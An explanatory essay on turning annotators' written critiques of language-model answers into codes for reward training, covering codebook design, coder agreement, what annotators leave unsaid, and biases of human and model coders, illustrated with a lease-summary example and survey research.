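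Coders next try the draft codebook on a sample, compare their results and revise the rules where the results differ. Suppose the summary has a paragraph on everything the tenant must pay. One coder classifies the missing deposit as an omission. Another calls it a factual error, because a list of payments without the deposit gives the wrong total. Both readings are reasonable, so the team adds a rule that anything left out is an omission, even if its absence misleads the reader. The two coders apply this rule in the next round and agree.

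The coders now agree more often, but their codes may be no closer to what the tenant meant, and the new rule puts a misleading gap in the same category as a trivial one. Conrad and Couper found a similar problem when they asked coders to classify 100 job descriptions and report their thinking as they went. The coders used informal rules that might have made them more consistent but had no bearing on the codes' accuracy.

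Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the practice and discussion until the coders are comfortable with the codes, then running a formal test and reporting agreement for each code separately. The test should use material the coders have not discussed. The team should decide beforehand how many times it will allow the test to be run, because the researchers' simulations show that repeated testing can inflate a common measure of agreement.

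### Three codebooks for the lease critique

The design of the codebook decides what even a perfect coder can record. Consider three designs:

- **Positive or negative.** The whole critique receives one of two codes. "I'd use it" points one way and the two complaints point the other, so suppose that the coder settles on "negative".
- **Five attributes.** The coder converts the critique into scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, clarity, usefulness and tone. Plausible scores are 2, 3, 5 and 4, with nothing to go on for tone.
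- **A list of errors.** The coder records the type, location and severity of each problem. This gives "wrong figure, notice period, major" and "omission, deposit, minor".

| Content of the critique | Positive or negative | Five attributes | List of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Nothing | Clarity 5, usefulness 4 | Nothing |
| Wrong notice period | A sign that something is wrong | Accuracy 2 | Type and location |
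| Correction (60 days) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, without a field for it |
| Missing deposit | Nothing specific | Completeness 3 | Type and location |
| Condition (a lawyer would notice) | Nothing | Nothing | At most an influence on severity |
| Severity | Nothing | Part of the accuracy score | A separate rating |

The first design can carry at most 1 bit per critique. The five scores allow 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, or at most 11.6 bits, though they will carry far less in practice because good answers tend to score well on several attributes at once. A higher limit also does not guarantee that the codes keep the right information. An accuracy score of 2 might stand for one dangerous mistake or several harmless ones. The tenant never mentioned tone, so a coder who enters 3 for it records an average mark where there was no comment. If the coder leaves the field empty instead, whoever combines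 the scores has to decide how to treat the missing value.

The list of errors keeps the most detail about what went wrong. Unlike the simpler codes, it can distinguish a wrong notice period from a misspelling of the landlord's name. But it doesn't record praise, so a clear summary and an almost unreadable one with the same two mistakes would produce identical lists.

Its severity ratings also depend heavily on the coder, since the tenant never rated the mistakes. The codebook could define a major error as one that might cause a reader to lose money or legal rights. The mistake about the notice period clearly qualifies. The one about the deposit may also qualify, but coders who know more about leases may rate it differently from those who know less.

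None of the three designs keeps the correction, even though "60 days" is probably the easiest part of the critique to copy. Codebooks are mostly used for counting, and corrections can't be added up. A free-text field for the right value would preserve the correction with little extra work. The condition is harder to preserve because somebody has to think of a code for it first.

### Several codes at once, and "other"

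Much of the loss from coding whole critiques comes from allowing only one code per unit. If the coder may choose several, the lease critique can receive "praise", "factual error", "omission" and "other", and nobody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. With four codes, choosing one carries at most 2 bits, but choosing any combination carries up to 4. Krippendorff suggests in his abstract for the ANES conference that sets of codes come somewhat closer to what respondents had in mind.

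Giving a critique several codes still does not record how many errors there were, or which error a severity rating refers to. Coders also differ in how readily they add another code. Requiring a yes-or-no decision on every code for every critique can reduce this difference, because coders are then less likely to leave out a code by oversight.

The codebook needs an "other" code because coders without one would force unusual remarks into the wrong categories. But "other" also puts the tenant's remark about lawyers together with, say, a complaint about the font, so the team needs to read what has collected there after each trial and create new codes for anything that recurs. A separate "unclear" code would help too. It would cover remarks that coders can't interpret, such as one where "that" could mean the notice period or the deposit, and leave "other" for remarks they understand but have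 no code for.

### A codebook of human values

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, took their codes from theory. They searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy, for papers on "human value", assigned each paper the value it was mainly about, and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers then used the categories to code 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected conversations, assigning one value to each text.

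| Value | Share of the coded texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Before the main coding, the five researchers held several rounds of discussion and practice. Each then coded the same 200 texts independently. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Obi and colleagues took this as confirmation that several people can apply the codes consistently once they understand them. The coders settled later differences by discussing them, changing the codebook or having a third coder decide.

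That seems right for these five people. But they had learned the categories partly by talking to one another, so their agreement may depend on understandings they never wrote down. Krippendorff, who devised the coefficient, argues that a reliability test should examine the written instructions, which are replicable if another agency's coders can get the same results from them alone. Five new coders working only from the written taxonomy would be a harder test, and their α could be much lower.

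A single α is also a poor measure of agreement on the rare codes. If the 200 texts had the proportions in the table, only about six concerned justice and rights. Even if no two coders had agreed on any of those six, α would have fallen by only about 0.04. The coding could therefore be excellent for information seeking and poor for justice, with α still at 0.85.

α also does not show that the codes are valid. The taxonomy separates information sought for a specific use from knowledge sought for personal enlightenment, so coders have to guess why somebody asked a question, and all five could make the same wrong guess. Even when coders agree on a text's main value, the one-value rule leaves out any others it contains. The researchers analysed both preferred and rejected conversations, so the shares in the table describe what the conversations were about, not which values the annotators rewarded.

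The choice of unit may also have affected the automated coding. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on their codes and used it to classify three whole datasets, including 338,704 texts from HH-RLHF. When people checked 500 of its classifications, they found 84% correct. But the model accepted at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair generally differ only in the chatbot's last reply. If the program cut longer texts off at that limit, as such programs usually do, the model would have received identical text for the preferred and rejected versions of many long conversations.

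### The Chief Justice question

A codebook can also fail because one of its rules is wrong. When William Rehnquist was Chief Justice of the United States, the American National Election Studies (ANES) asked people what job he held and counted "a justice on the Supreme Court" as an incorrect answer. Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court*, argued that flawed measures like this one had made the public look more ignorant about the Court than it was.

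Accounts of the rule differ. According to Gibson's abstract for the ANES conference, respondents had to name Rehnquist as Chief Justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, which was not the official title. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, write that the coders in 2000 required the official "Chief Justice of the United States", which people rarely use in conversation. Under either version, somebody who knew that Rehnquist sat on the Supreme Court received the same code as somebody who had never heard of him.

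Bullock and Rader recoded the answers under a milder rule, which counted an answer as fully correct if it mentioned "chief justice" together with either "Supreme Court" or "United States". In 2000, 8% of respondents met this rule. Another 25% came close, for example by mentioning the Supreme Court but not the position of chief justice, so 33% gave at least a roughly correct answer, about four times the share who met the rule. In 2012, when the question was about John Roberts, 13% met the rule and another 18% came close.

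The public's actual knowledge is harder to measure. When Gibson and Caldeira asked people to pick the chief justice from three names, 71% chose Rehnquist. That is a far better result, but some must have guessed, and recognising a name is easier than recalling a job. The list of names also matters. Across six surveys that asked people to identify Roberts, the share of correct answers ranged from 28% to 69%.

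In 2017, Bullock and Rader tested this with 1,961 American adults and questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate. Offering five plausible answers instead of an open question raised the share of correct responses by 6 percentage points, while offering three easy ones raised it by 35. The strict rule clearly missed knowledge that people had expressed, but a multiple-choice estimate of how much depends on which answers are offered.

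DeBell (2013), in *Harder Than It Looks*, concluded that ANES had coded political knowledge for two decades with procedures that were "neither reliable nor replicable". Greater consistency alone would have made the coding of the Rehnquist question reliable but not valid, because coders would have marked "a Supreme Court justice" as wrong every time. DeBell proposed specific written rules with a reason for each, credit for partly correct answers, several independent coders, and tests of both reliability and validity.

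A developer could easily make the same mistake with critiques. Suppose the codebook allows "factual error" only if the annotator supplies the correct information. The lease critique qualifies because it gives the correct notice period, 60 days. Another tenant who writes "the notice period is wrong" has reported the same error, but coders would have to put that complaint under "other". They would find the rule easy to follow, yet the language model would appear to make fewer factual errors than people had reported. A developer who stored only the codes could not correct the results as Bullock and Rader did for 2000, because that correction required the original answers.

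The most direct way to check the codes is to ask the people who wrote the text. Krippendorff calls the match between codes and the writers' understanding semantic validity. He reports that when content analysts showed writers the codes, the codes very often had nothing to do with what the writers had in mind. Survey researchers could return to a sample of respondents and ask what they meant. Developers can do this more easily if their annotators are under contract. They could show the tenant the codes "omission, deposit, minor" and ask whether the deposit was a minor matter.

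### How often researchers publish their codebooks

Outsiders can find a bad coding rule only if they can read the codebook. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined all 956 articles that four leading psychology journals published in 2020 and 2021. In 200 of these, people had coded open-ended material such as interviews, written answers or video. Only 72 of the 200 (36%) provided a codebook, whether in the article or in supplementary files. In 46 (23%), the codebook had enough detail, meaning that it described most categories and gave examples for any that were not self-evident.

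Agreement statistics were much more common than codebooks. About 79% of the 200 articles named the statistic behind their agreement figures, so at least 86 articles named one without providing a codebook. Readers of those articles can see how well the coders agreed but not which rules they followed. Obi and colleagues did better than most because they published descriptions of their seven values and the texts they had coded. Other researchers can check the 0.85 agreement figure by having five new coders apply those descriptions to the same texts.

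## What annotators leave unsaid

Even with a good codebook, coders see only the annotator's words. People mention what stands out to them and leave out what they take for granted, so the codes record what came to mind, which can differ a good deal from what mattered.

The lease critique doesn't mention tone. The tenant may have liked the tone without thinking to say so, may not care how a lease summary sounds, or may have been too busy checking figures to notice. If the codebook gives +1 for a good tone and −1 for a bad one, a tenant who liked the tone should count as +1 and one who doesn't care as 0. A tenant who didn't notice has no opinion yet, and might find the summary patronising on a second reading. A coder who enters 0 whenever a critique doesn't mention tone gives all three the same score.

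This can even reverse the result. Suppose 100 tenants read a summary written in a friendly tone, which 90 like and 10 dislike. If a like counts as +1 and a dislike as −1, their average score should be +0.8. But people often complain more readily than they praise, so perhaps 8 of the 10 complain and only 5 of the 90 praise the tone. If everyone else is scored as zero, the average is (5 − 8)/100 = −0.03, and the reward slightly discourages a tone that 90% of the tenants like. Leaving out the silent tenants lowers the average further, to (5 − 8)/13 ≈ −0.23, because most of those who comment are unhappy.

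### A game with coloured shapes

Silence can still carry information, and Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built a program that uses it in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. They designed a two-player game in which the learner steers a robot around a screen and collects coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. The teacher sees the values, watches the learner play, and sends chat messages after each round. Each level has 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner has 8 seconds, enough time to reach only one corner.

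The researchers recruited 104 pairs of people, who played ten levels each. Teachers could write whatever they liked, and the researchers sorted their feedback into three forms.

| Form | Example | What it refers to | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | The objects the learner just collected | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | The features it names | 34% |
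| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | 6% |

Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

To learn from these messages, a program first splits them at punctuation marks. VADER, a ready-made tool for rating the sentiment of social media posts, then scores each piece. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from −30 to 30. For example, "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13. A classifier identifies the form of each piece, which determines the features it refers to.

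The program then looks for values that would explain the sentiment:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Each w is the value of one feature to the teacher, and each f is the share of the message that refers to that feature. Bayesian linear regression starts with a guess for every w and a measure of its uncertainty, and revises both after each message. Here, every guess starts at 0 with a variance of 25, which makes the program about 95% confident that the value lies between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5. After the message about light-blue squares, the estimate of their value becomes

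25/(25 + 0.5) × 13 ≈ 12.7

One clear message therefore moves the estimate nearly all the way to the sentiment score. (It can overshoot the true maximum of 10, but the program only needs signs and relative sizes to choose a route.)

Praise is vaguer. Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. Pink squares are 0.75 of the objects collected and yellow circles 0.25, and their estimated values rise to about 19.8 and 6.6. The yellow circle gets some credit even if it lost the learner points, just as a high rating for a whole answer gives credit to its mistakes.

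The program described so far is the "literal" learner. The "pragmatic" learner adds two rules, which the researchers based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation:

1. **A neutral mention counts as positive.** Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left". VADER finds no sentiment in these words, but a teacher would hardly bring them up for no reason, so the program enters +15.
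2. **Unmentioned features lose value.** After each message, the program makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the message did not refer to.

The researchers also trained a small neural network, the "inference network", to predict the values directly from a message and the objects collected. They then recruited 148 more people and paired each teacher with one of the three programs.

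| Learner | Average score in live play (% of the best possible) |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Inference network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

Sumers and colleagues found that the pragmatic learner scored 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% confidence interval, 2.7 to 12.9). The pragmatic learner's two rules helped most with descriptive feedback, where a teacher has to choose which shapes to name. But the researchers added the rules for silence and neutral mentions together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

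The pragmatic learner's result is more impressive than it looks in the table, because human learners also saw their scores after each round and the programs did not. However, some human learners ignored their teachers, and the researchers kept those pairs in the data.

The rules suit this game particularly well. It has three colours and three shapes, and a learner with 8 seconds loses little by ignoring whatever the teacher did not recommend. The researchers also chose the −30 by testing which values worked in the game. A chatbot's answer has far more features than any critique could mention, so the same rule would mark down almost all of them.

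### Unmentioned features as irrelevant

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant to the choice, rather than as bad. A person compares two items, says which is better and names the features that mattered. The program then swaps the other features between the two items, on the assumption that the person's preference would stay the same.

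Suppose the tenant prefers the second, stiffer summary "because it has the right notice period and mentions the deposit". The tenant doesn't mention tone, so the program creates a new pair in which the accurate summary is friendly and the inaccurate one is stiff, and labels the accurate one as the winner. A reward model trained on both pairs can no longer attribute the win to the stiff tone. If the summaries differ in four unmentioned features, swapping them in every possible combination produces 2⁴ − 1 = 15 extra pairs from one judgement.

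The researchers considered a bolder version that treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant whatever its value, but chose to swap only the values in the pair being compared. This is wise because a tenant who doesn't mind whether a summary is friendly or stiff may still object to an insulting one.

They first tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell, using simulated users who answered perfectly. One version learned only from choices between two mushrooms. Other versions also used a preference on each feature, the swaps, or both. The version with both learned the true values from the fewest examples. As expected, its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, because the assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant is then correct for the other five.

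In a second test, the researchers used real people's written descriptions of 20 sets of flight preferences. GPT-4 listed which of eight features mattered according to each description. The combined method again did better than choices alone, even though some descriptions were messy.

The researchers also ran a user study on the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who had to give a preference on every feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who chose and also described the important features were not significantly slower or more frustrated than those who only chose. This is odd, because they did the same task plus some writing, but with 12 people per group it may be due to chance.

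A bigger limitation is that the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The researchers gave them a list of what each feature was worth and taught them to calculate a mushroom's score. The teachers in the game with coloured shapes could also see the values. Somebody reading from a list knows exactly what matters and leaves out only what doesn't. The tenant has no list, so both experiments test silence under unusually favourable conditions.

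### Two cases from the lease

Giving lower scores to what an annotator doesn't mention would sometimes be right. Suppose a nine-section summary has to fit on half a page, and the developer asks the tenant which sections to keep. The tenant names the rent, the notice period and the deposit. The other six, including one on the history of the landlord's company, deserve lower scores because they compete with those three for space and the tenant had every reason to name anything worth keeping.

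The original critique does not mention the rent, probably because the summary gave the right figure, as tenants expect. Giving the rent a negative score would penalise the summary for getting it right, and a language model trained on such rewards might learn to leave the rent out. Calling the rent irrelevant would do less harm but would still be wrong, since the tenant would certainly have objected to a false figure.

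In the first case the tenant is recommending things, and in the second the tenant is reporting problems. Critiques contain both, but annotators can easily overlook anything that meets their expectations. A rule that penalises qualities the critiques don't mention will therefore tend to penalise the ones that answers most reliably have.

### Open and closed questions

To measure how much people leave out, survey researchers have asked the same question with and without a list of answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known experiments in 1979, and *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews them in detail. One experiment asked people what they would most prefer in a job. When the list included important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, 59.1% chose it. Only 21.3% of those who answered in their own words said something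 comparable. For chances of advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%.

Nearly 60% of the open answers fit none of the list's five options, because people mentioned things like pleasant work and good conditions. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using the open answers, but the new options still covered only 58% of what people said.

A poll after the 2008 American presidential election had a similar result. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when it was one of five options, but only 35% named it unprompted. A coder who treated silence about the economy as indifference would have been wrong about many of these voters.

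A list may not bring out people's real opinions either. In *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out that listed options draw attention and can change what people think about. Lists can also make an issue look less important. In KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, foreign policy came third among the issues that voters volunteered but seventh of nine when they rated each issue on a list.

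Neither open questions nor fixed lists are clearly more valid. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open comments, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. But Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-designed list sometimes classifies people more accurately. These findings can both be true if people usually care about the issues they mention but may also care about issues they don't. Global warming may be an example. Few Americans name it as the country's most important problem, but Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about it when they changed the question.

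### Asking about each attribute

The obvious remedy is to ask the tenant about tone directly, though a list of checkboxes has the same problem as a critique. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, note that an empty box may mean that the option does not apply, that the person is undecided, or that they overlooked it. This is also true of HelpSteer3's checkboxes.

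In one set of surveys, university students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on a checklist and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each option. The yes-or-no version took about two and a half times as long on average. Students who spent longer than average on a checklist marked 5.6 options, which suggests that the others were skimming.

Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, tested the two formats by asking 4,581 American adults about misfortunes such as losing a job. Yes-or-no questions raised the reported rates by 8 percentage points on average but barely changed which misfortunes were most common. They considered the higher figures more accurate, since people are more likely to hide a misfortune than to invent one.

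That argument is weaker for opinions. In an earlier Pew survey, 44% of people selected "honor and duty are my core values" from a checklist, but 78% said it described them well when they had to answer yes or no. Nobody knows how much of the 34-point difference came from people who already held that view before they were asked. A question about tone is probably closer to the one about honor and duty than to a question about losing a job, so the tenant might form an opinion on the spot.

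Asking the questions after the tenant has written the critique at least keeps them from influencing it. It is less suggestive to ask "What else affected your judgement?" and let a language model follow up on the reply. Haaland and colleagues describe interviews of this kind about why people don't invest in shares. Each interview cost less than ten cents in computing. Personal experiences came up often in the interviews but hardly ever in answers to a fixed series of open questions.

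### Modelling the silence

If the developer cannot ask, coders can at least enter "not mentioned" instead of 0. This takes almost no extra work and distinguishes silence from an explicit "the tone was neither good nor bad". But simply leaving these entries out of the average produced the −0.23 in the example with 100 tenants.

A better method is to estimate how likely people are to stay silent in each situation. Suppose 10% of summaries have a poor tone, and annotators complain about 60% of those and praise the tone of 10% of the rest. Then

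P(poor tone | silence) = (0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

Silence halves the chance that the tone was poor, so it is mildly good news. For a request for a funny poem, it could be bad news. If half of the poems are funny, and annotators praise 70% of the funny ones and complain about 30% of the others, then

P(funny | silence) = (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

These rates are invented, but a developer could measure real ones. After the annotators have written their critiques, the developer asks a random sample of them about every attribute and compares their answers with what they had mentioned. The developer can then apply the sample's rates to everyone else's critiques. The sample's answers may still include some opinions that people formed only because they were asked.

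The rates will also differ between people. Haaland and colleagues report that how much effort people are willing to put into open answers can vary systematically between groups. Silence about tone means less in a ten-word critique than in one that goes through the summary line by line, so the developer would need separate rates for brief and thorough annotators.

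## Biases of the people and models that do the coding

Measuring how often annotators leave things out helps a developer interpret their silence, but what they do say may be mistaken, and coders may misread it. Annotator bias can keep a complaint out of the critique altogether. If the lease summary had stated the 30-day notice period so confidently that the tenant never checked it, the critique would mention only the deposit, and no coder could recover the missing complaint. Coder bias can lose the complaint even when the tenant reports that the notice period is wrong. A coder who has already decided from "It's clear and I'd use it" that the tenant is satisfied may code the whole critique as "praise".

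A developer can tell coding errors from the tenant's own errors by repeating one step at a time. If a second coder gives the same critique different codes, the problem is in the coding. Agreement between coders isn't evidence that the tenant was right, so a second person also has to read the same summary and look for errors the tenant missed.

### Annotators and confident answers

Checking a fact takes effort, and people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how this affects feedback. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to vary the style, for example to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller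 sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style of the answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported too few errors in every style. More worryingly, they considered the assertive answers the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the differences they found between styles rest on a handful of errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

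By the same logic, a summary that says "You must give 30 days' notice" would attract fewer complaints than one that says "The notice period appears to be 30 days", even though both are wrong. More assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality (correlation 0.68). This may be because good answers sound more confident, but a language model trained on such scores could still learn to sound confident.

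### Halo effects

A strong impression of one aspect of an answer can affect how a person judges the rest, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by showing annotators some answers that a model had written for a different request. These misplaced answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves. The researchers told annotators to judge each type of error separately, and to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but annotators still reported more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced answers. They did not report more repetition or refusals, presumably because these are easy to see.

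A tenant who is annoyed about the notice period might call a clear summary confusing. Coders can also let a problem with one attribute affect their score for another. With the five-attribute codebook, a coder who has just read "30 days' notice when the lease says 60" may lower the clarity score from 5 to 3, even though the tenant praised the summary's clarity. Coders can reduce this effect by scoring one attribute for a whole batch of critiques before they start on the next.

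### The effect of the form

The questions on a form and their order also change the answers. In the same study, two groups rated overall quality from 1 to 5, but one group first went through a checklist of ten error types. That group's ratings followed almost every type of error more closely.

The checklist changed which model had the highest average rating. Without it, Falcon 40B averaged 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76. With it, Falcon fell to 3.66 and MPT averaged 3.77. Crowdworkers had found that Falcon's answers misrepresented the request more often than MPT's, in 8.1% of cases compared with 3.1%, and the checklist presumably drew raters' attention to this. The differences are small and different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the change in order may be due to chance.

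Neither open-ended feedback nor a checkbox is always better, as with open and closed survey questions. A checkbox such as "Key information is missing" might lead the tenant to notice the deposit, but it would hide what the tenant notices unprompted.

### Habits of human coders

Coders who are unsure or tired can fall back on a familiar or very general code, because it is rarely plainly wrong. In *A Study of Coder Variability*, Kalton and Stowell (1979) had six professional coders code answers to six survey questions and found sizeable unreliability, especially for general and "catch-all" codes. In the lease critique, a coder who has just assigned "factual error" forty times may assign it even to the missing deposit.

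Some codebooks encourage this by naming a default code for doubtful cases. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn that such a rule can raise agreement but reduce validity, because coders will assign the default to remarks that do not fit it.

One coder's habits do more damage if that coder handles a large share of the critiques. Sturgis (2004), in *The effect of coding error on time use surveys estimates*, applied Kalton and Stowell's method to a British survey in which people kept diaries of their activities. Five coders coded the same 40 diaries, which allowed Sturgis to estimate how alike each coder's errors were and how much uncertainty this added to the results. The usual formula multiplies the variance of an estimate, such as the share of critiques that report a factual error, by

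1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − r)

Here m is the number of critiques per coder, r is the reliability of the code, and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same coder. If each coder handles 1,000 critiques, r is 0.9 and ρ is 0.01, the factor is about 2, so the developer has the precision of half as many critiques. If ten times as many coders handle 100 critiques each, the factor falls to 1.1.

**Severity and leniency.** Coders also apply different standards. One calls the missing deposit "minor" and another "major". If the strict coder handles all the leases and the lenient one all the programming, the language model will seem worse at leases than it is. Assigning critiques to coders at random prevents this, and a shared batch of critiques lets the developer estimate how strict each coder is. Leniency may harm training more than severity, since Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF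 in LLMs*, argue that overly low scores do less harm in the long run than overly high ones.

**Avoidance of extremes.** People often save the ends of a scale for something better or worse that might come later. Suppose the wrong notice period deserves a 5 for severity and the missing deposit a 2. A coder who never uses 1 or 5 will enter 4 and 2, shrinking the gap from three points to two. Models can bunch their scores too, as GPT-3.5 did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. A written example for each point on the scale helps because the coder compares a critique with the examples instead of an imagined worst case.

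**Order.** A mistake about a notice period looks grave after twenty critiques about spelling. After twenty about dangerous medical advice, it looks routine.

Coders' standards can also drift over time after their training. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend regular discussions to prevent this. But coders who talk every week may drift together, so their agreement stays high even as the meaning of "major" changes. If the tenant's complaint counts as major in January and minor in June, the developer will think the language model has improved when it hasn't.

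### Giving the job to a language model

A language model can code thousands of critiques overnight. Given the codebook, a critique and usually a few worked examples, it returns codes or a list of the claims it has found. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, used a fairly careful version of this procedure. They gave the model one interview exchange and one code at a time, with a detailed definition of the code and four coded examples. The model had to explain its interpretation before naming the code. For the lease critique, the prompt would contain the codebook's entry for "factual error", four coded critiques and the tenant's words. The model might reply that the tenant reports a wrong notice period and that the code applies. The developer would then repeat this for "omission" and the other codes.

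Sociologists coded 789 of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. The researchers compared the sociologists' codes with those of GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 2, and small classifiers they had trained on the sociologists' work. On interviews held out for testing, GPT-3.5 matched the sociologists' decisions 90.9% of the time, and the small classifiers matched them 96.9% of the time.

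The errors followed patterns. The language models assigned most codes too often, and some much more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations 1.2 times as often as religious ones, whereas GPT-3.5 found them about three times as often. Errors also depended on who was speaking. GPT-3.5's codes suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions for a son than for a daughter, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

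Rare codes are especially easy to overuse. Suppose 2% of critiques warn of a danger to the reader, and the model wrongly finds such a warning in 5% of the others. Even if it catches every real warning, false ones will outnumber them by more than two to one (4.9% of all critiques against 2%). The model might well miscode the tenant's mention of a lawyer as a warning of legal risk.

Coding errors that depend on who wrote the feedback are harder to notice. If a model recognises "the notice period is wrong" more reliably than "it says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60", the reward will reflect feedback from blunt people more than feedback from indirect people.

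The interviews were a hard test because the researchers worked from machine translations and the interviewees came from a setting that is rare in training data. The small classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from the same sociologists who set the standard. English critiques of chatbots should be easier to code, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

### What coding errors do to conclusions

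In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 18 models, up to GPT-4o. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science, had every model code the texts with several prompts, and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then checked whether each conclusion matched the one reached using human codes.

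The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures weight hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. GPT-4o's codes showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human codes showed none. When the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's codes missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

Part of this comes from a strict definition of a wrong conclusion. A conclusion counts as wrong even if the result is just significant with human codes and just misses significance with the model's. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human coders did not predict fewer errors, so a developer cannot assume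 that a model will apply a code reliably just because people find it easy.

The prompt's style and level of detail explained very little of the risk on average. Yet for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. A developer who wants to show that a new chatbot gets fewer complaints about factual errors than the old one could probably do so by trying prompts until one gives that result. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

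### Newer models

Better models make fewer coding errors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four education tasks they compared, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said.

The researchers also asked how many of the remaining errors come from ambiguity in the task. They had two graduate students code some of the same items and compared the students' error rate, h, with the model's, m. Their formula attributes this much of the model's error to the task:

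hm/(h + m)

By this estimate, the rate of errors due to the task differed by less than one percentage point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so nearly all the improvement came from a drop in errors due to the model. Taking a majority vote over five outputs from the same model didn't remove the errors due to the task either.

Some of that stability follows from the formula. If people err on 5% of items and a model errs on 40%, the formula attributes 4.4 points to the task. If a better model errs on 20%, the formula still attributes 4.0 points to the task. The underlying idea is still plausible, because no model can tell from the critique alone what "that" means in the remark about lawyers.

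Xu and colleagues also review earlier findings that models favour longer options and options that come early in a list. If a model can choose only one code for the lease critique and "praise" heads the list, the order could decide the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports widespread disagreement even among frontier models, and argues that choosing a model as a coder also means choosing its particular pattern of errors.

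### Why copies of a model agree

Several runs of the same model can agree and still be wrong, because they all rely on the same training. If one run codes a tenant's "I'd use it" as meaning the tenant found nothing seriously wrong, the others probably will too. Developers sometimes treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose three coders each get a yes-or-no code wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of critiques, and the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they are copies that make identical errors, they agree on every critique, but the majority is wrong on 10%, more than three times as often.

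Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

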